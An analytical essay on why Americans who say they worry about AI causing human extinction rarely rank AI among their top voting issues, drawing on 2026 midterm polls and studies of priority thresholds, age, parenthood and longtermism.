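Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to be a top issue for voters either. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey from April, asked them which three issues would be most important to Americans in the November midterms. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, and AI and data centers together got 6%.

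### Did the September warnings change this?

Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings about three months after The Argument's poll, and by the end of September 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Argument doesn't seem to have repeated its question since then. The best later ranking comes from an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, taken between October 8 and 12, which asked about the most important issues in people's vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives these results:

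| Issue | Named it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

AI's 35% in AP-NORC's poll isn't directly comparable with its 6% in The Argument's, because The Argument counted only two issues per person and AP-NORC let people name many. The five AP-NORC shares add up to 337%, so the average person chose more than three of these five issues alone. Someone who chose all five would count towards AI's 35% but might well leave AI out of their top two.

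So these polls can't show whether the gap between worry and ranking narrowed after September, but the gap was still wide. If the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC samples are comparable, at least 38% of adults (73% minus 35%) were concerned about human survival but didn't count AI among the most important issues in their vote, even though they could name several issues.

Familiar issues topped other polls from the same weeks. The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In Pew's poll, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share naming it reached a new high in early October (YouGov, 2026, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*). Economic worries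 also came first in NBC's exit polls in November (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

AI did play a part in the campaign, though often for reasons other than extinction. EconoTimes reports that 72% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, and that 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes similar opposition among people who had just voted. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. If he had named AI as an important issue, he would have raised its share for a reason unrelated to human survival.

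### Calling something a priority and putting it first

People's answers also depend on what "priority" means in the question. The table puts four results side by side.

| Question | Asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control? | September 2026 | About 80% |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war? | 2023 | 59% |
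| Is AI among the most important issues in your vote? | October 2026 | 35% |
| Is AI one of your top two issues? | May–June 2026 | 6% |

A person can say yes to the first two questions, or to similar ones about cancer, schools and clean water, without giving anything up. Only the last question forces people to leave something out. Most people who want AI controlled could therefore be sincere, despite the fall from 80% to 6%. They want many things from the government, and AI control is seldom one of the two they want most.

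The 59% comes from a Rethink Priorities survey about the Center for AI Safety's statement, in which 26% disagreed with the statement. To find out why, Rethink Priorities put the statement to 1,101 new respondents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

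| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which must have encouraged people to compare AI with them. Many respondents did and considered AI less dangerous, but some of them may still want it regulated. Others brought up problems that the statement doesn't mention, most often climate change. One wrote that the changing environment would make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could.

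None of the themes is about who would suffer. If many people had written that they didn't care about later generations, or that AI would never affect them or their children, the researchers would probably have made a theme for those answers. But some answers about timing suggest that people were thinking mainly of those alive today. One respondent disagreed because they thought AI would not threaten extinction within the next century. That would not reassure someone who cared a lot about the year 2200, unless they assumed that people in the 2100s would solve the problem.

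The median age of those who disagreed was 30. Among the younger half, 43% said that other problems were more important, compared with 28% of the older half. The older half more often denied that AI would cause extinction. Younger people have more years to lose if AI kills everyone, but they also have more years to lose to a hotter climate, so self-interest doesn't determine which of the two they should put first. Rethink Priorities treats the age result as exploratory and warns that people may have made up their reasons after deciding they disagreed.

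### How likely would extinction have to be?

Coleman and colleagues asked people how high the risk of extinction would have to be before they made preventing it the top priority, rather than asking for their reasons. They ran five studies with a total of 2,147 participants in the United States and China. People saw preventing extinction as one of several priorities for society and thought it deserved far more of society's resources. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century from all causes together, but thought the chance would have to be about 30% for prevention to be the highest priority.

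It is consistent to want much more spending on a problem without putting it first, and the cost-benefit studies support a similar position.

The 30% threshold is harder to defend if one counts expected deaths. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than are at stake in most election issues. People may doubt that spending would reduce the risk much, or they may not multiply probabilities by deaths.

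The threshold makes more sense for someone who cares only about her own survival. If the 5% is spread evenly over the rest of the century, a 40-year-old with 40 years left has a little under a 3% chance of dying in an extinction. Her chance of dying of cancer is about one in six. Extinction would on average take more years from her than cancer, which mostly kills old people, but she could still reasonably care more about health care. Her five-year-old can expect to live until about the end of the century, so the child's chance of dying in an extinction is nearly the full 5%. It therefore makes sense for a parent to rank extinction higher on her child's behalf than on her own, though 5% is still far below 30%.

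Neither number is precise. People are poor at expressing small risks as percentages, and the wording of the question can affect what they think a number means. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a forum post about an earlier survey, describes a 2015 study in which the lowest option, 1 in 100, was labelled "No chance, almost no chance" and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". If Coleman's participants think of percentages the same way, "30%" may only mean that extinction would have to become a serious possibility.

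These numbers also long predate the warnings of September 2026. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reported the same medians. Anyone who has since accepted Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade may already be past the threshold. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%.

That makes The Argument's result more puzzling. Voters who call extinction "likely" should put the chance above 30%, and by the typical American's own standard they should then put it first. Yet hardly any of them put AI even in their top two. Perhaps many use "likely" for anything they can imagine happening, or perhaps people who name a threshold in a survey don't apply it when they think about what they want from a government.

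### Can arguments change the ranking?

Coleman and colleagues tested whether arguments would make people give a higher priority to preventing extinction, and found that the arguments did little to change people's judgements.

By contrast, a short reminder about the long-term consequences changed how people in Schubert and colleagues' experiments compared two catastrophes. The studies used different questions and samples, but both results are plausible. People can quickly accept that extinction would destroy the future as well as kill the living. To rank it higher among their priorities, they also have to believe that it could really happen and that somebody can prevent it, and they have to rank something else lower.

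A Harvard event in March 2026 might suggest that arguments can have a larger effect. After an hour with Nate Soares, who gave a short talk and then answered objections and questions, the share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 73% to 85%. The share who agreed at all rose from 93% to 96%.

But these people had chosen to attend, and most already agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares them with two other groups shown the same statement. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Forty people answered only before the talk, and they may have been less impressed than the 89 who answered both times. Soares also co-wrote the survey report. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously.

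The event also tested something easier to achieve than what Coleman's team attempted. People can agree that AI extinction should be "a global priority" alongside other risks without ranking it above any of them. A retired teacher in the audience could have strongly agreed and still made her usual yearly donation to a cancer charity.

### Why doesn't worry become a priority?

Most of the public probably ranks AI risk low because they consider extinction unlikely. If the typical American puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5% from all causes, their estimate for AI must be lower, and the price of food is a problem now. That reason can't apply to the quarter of voters who called AI extinction likely, unless they meant something much weaker by "likely".

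Those voters' priorities probably have more to do with how far off they expect a catastrophe to be. Americans voting in the midterms were choosing their representatives for the next two years, and a woman who expects extinction around 2070 may think Congress has time to deal with inflation first. Among people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement, about one in five said AI wasn't a threat yet. Rethink Priorities points out that many of them didn't explain why a later danger needs no preparation now. One said that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. These responses date from 2023, so some of these people may have changed their minds.

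Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with The Argument's editor, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They cite as evidence that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. That fits their explanation, but voters may also have thought that workers in other industries didn't need protection.

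Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but the polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way. That crisis would have to be a smaller disaster, because extinction itself would be too late.

Helplessness may matter too, but there is no sign in the polls that people think governments are powerless over AI. According to EconoTimes, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations and thought the government wasn't taking the risks seriously enough.

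Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, whereas voters in the exit polls strongly preferred Democrats on the economy. An issue can't help people choose between two candidates who seem equally bad at handling it. Some people who are very worried about AI may have left it off when listing the issues that mattered to their *vote*, so polls about elections may understate how much they care.

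Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that people avoid thinking about death, so they would answer a pollster's question about extinction and then put it out of their minds. This is possible, but health care and the Iran war also involve death, and well over half of AP-NORC's respondents named each. If people avoid the thought of AI killing them, it can't be only because the thought is about dying. Perhaps they find it easier to think about dangers they have seen other people survive.

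Competition from nearer threats is the explanation most relevant to parents. High living costs, inadequate health care and war can harm a child this year. A mother who can't afford her son's asthma medicine may believe that AI could kill him in 2045, but she will probably vote for whoever promises cheaper prescriptions, for his sake. Issue rankings compare dangers, not the people they threaten, so AI's low rank is no evidence that parents care little about their children. Concern for their children may even lead parents to rank AI lower, because that concern gives them so many other things to worry about.

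Concerns such as the price of medicine hardly affect the distant future, so a longtermist who follows her theory has much less reason than a parent to put them first. This suggests that longtermists should rank AI risk higher than parents who are equally convinced of the danger.

### Fear for family, longtermism and ranking in the same people

To test that prediction, researchers would have to ask the same people how they rank AI risk, how much they fear for themselves and their family, and how much they care about the long-run future. They would then have to compare people who think the danger equally likely. None of the polls and studies discussed here does this, so they provide no figure for how strongly each kind of concern is linked to ranking AI high.

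The Argument's poll relates voters' beliefs about extinction to how high they ranked AI, but it doesn't show whom they were worried about. Only 2% of the 3,008 voters, about 60 people, both expected extinction and ranked AI high. That is too few to compare parents with non-parents or longtermists with everyone else. Finding 1,000 such people would require surveying about 50,000 voters. Asking everyone to divide 100 points among ten issues would be cheaper, because even the answers of people who put AI sixth would provide some information.

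Some evidence links longtermist judgements to ranking risks to humanity's survival high. In Schubert and colleagues' study, people who put reducing these risks first were far more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. But the study didn't measure how afraid they were for themselves or their families, so some could have ranked these risks first because they feared for their children.

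*The Case for Longtermism* (2024), by the psychologists Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young, links concern for the far future with action on climate change. If the same holds for AI, people with longtermist beliefs should give AI risk a higher priority than others do. But the result may not apply to AI, because someone can support a carbon tax for the sake of later generations and still think that human extinction from AI is nonsense.

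Matthew Billet and his colleagues found that a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. Their paper *End of world beliefs are common* reports that such beliefs predict how people perceive and respond to global risks. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet makes a causal claim, saying that these beliefs influence people's responses. The influence could also run the other way, since someone already frightened by wars and new technology may conclude that the end is near.

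People who expect the world to end soon don't always have a reason to prevent it, even if they and their children would die. A Christian who believes that God will end the world and save the faithful may look forward to it, while an atheist who expects AI to kill her family by 2040 has strong reason to want it stopped. A survey that asked only whether people expect the world to end in their lifetime would group these two together, so researchers could learn little from it about whether fear for oneself or one's family leads people to give AI risk a higher priority.

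A project that began in May 2025 may provide better data. ORI's *The End of the World* describes plans for nationally representative surveys and experiments on human extinction and the catastrophes that might cause it. The researchers, who call the existing research scanty, want to learn how people's views of the threat, and of what can be done about it, relate to their intentions to protect themselves or look for information. People can intend to act on a danger without putting it above other problems, so the surveys would also need to ask them to rank it against those problems, and to ask separately about fear for themselves, their families and later generations.
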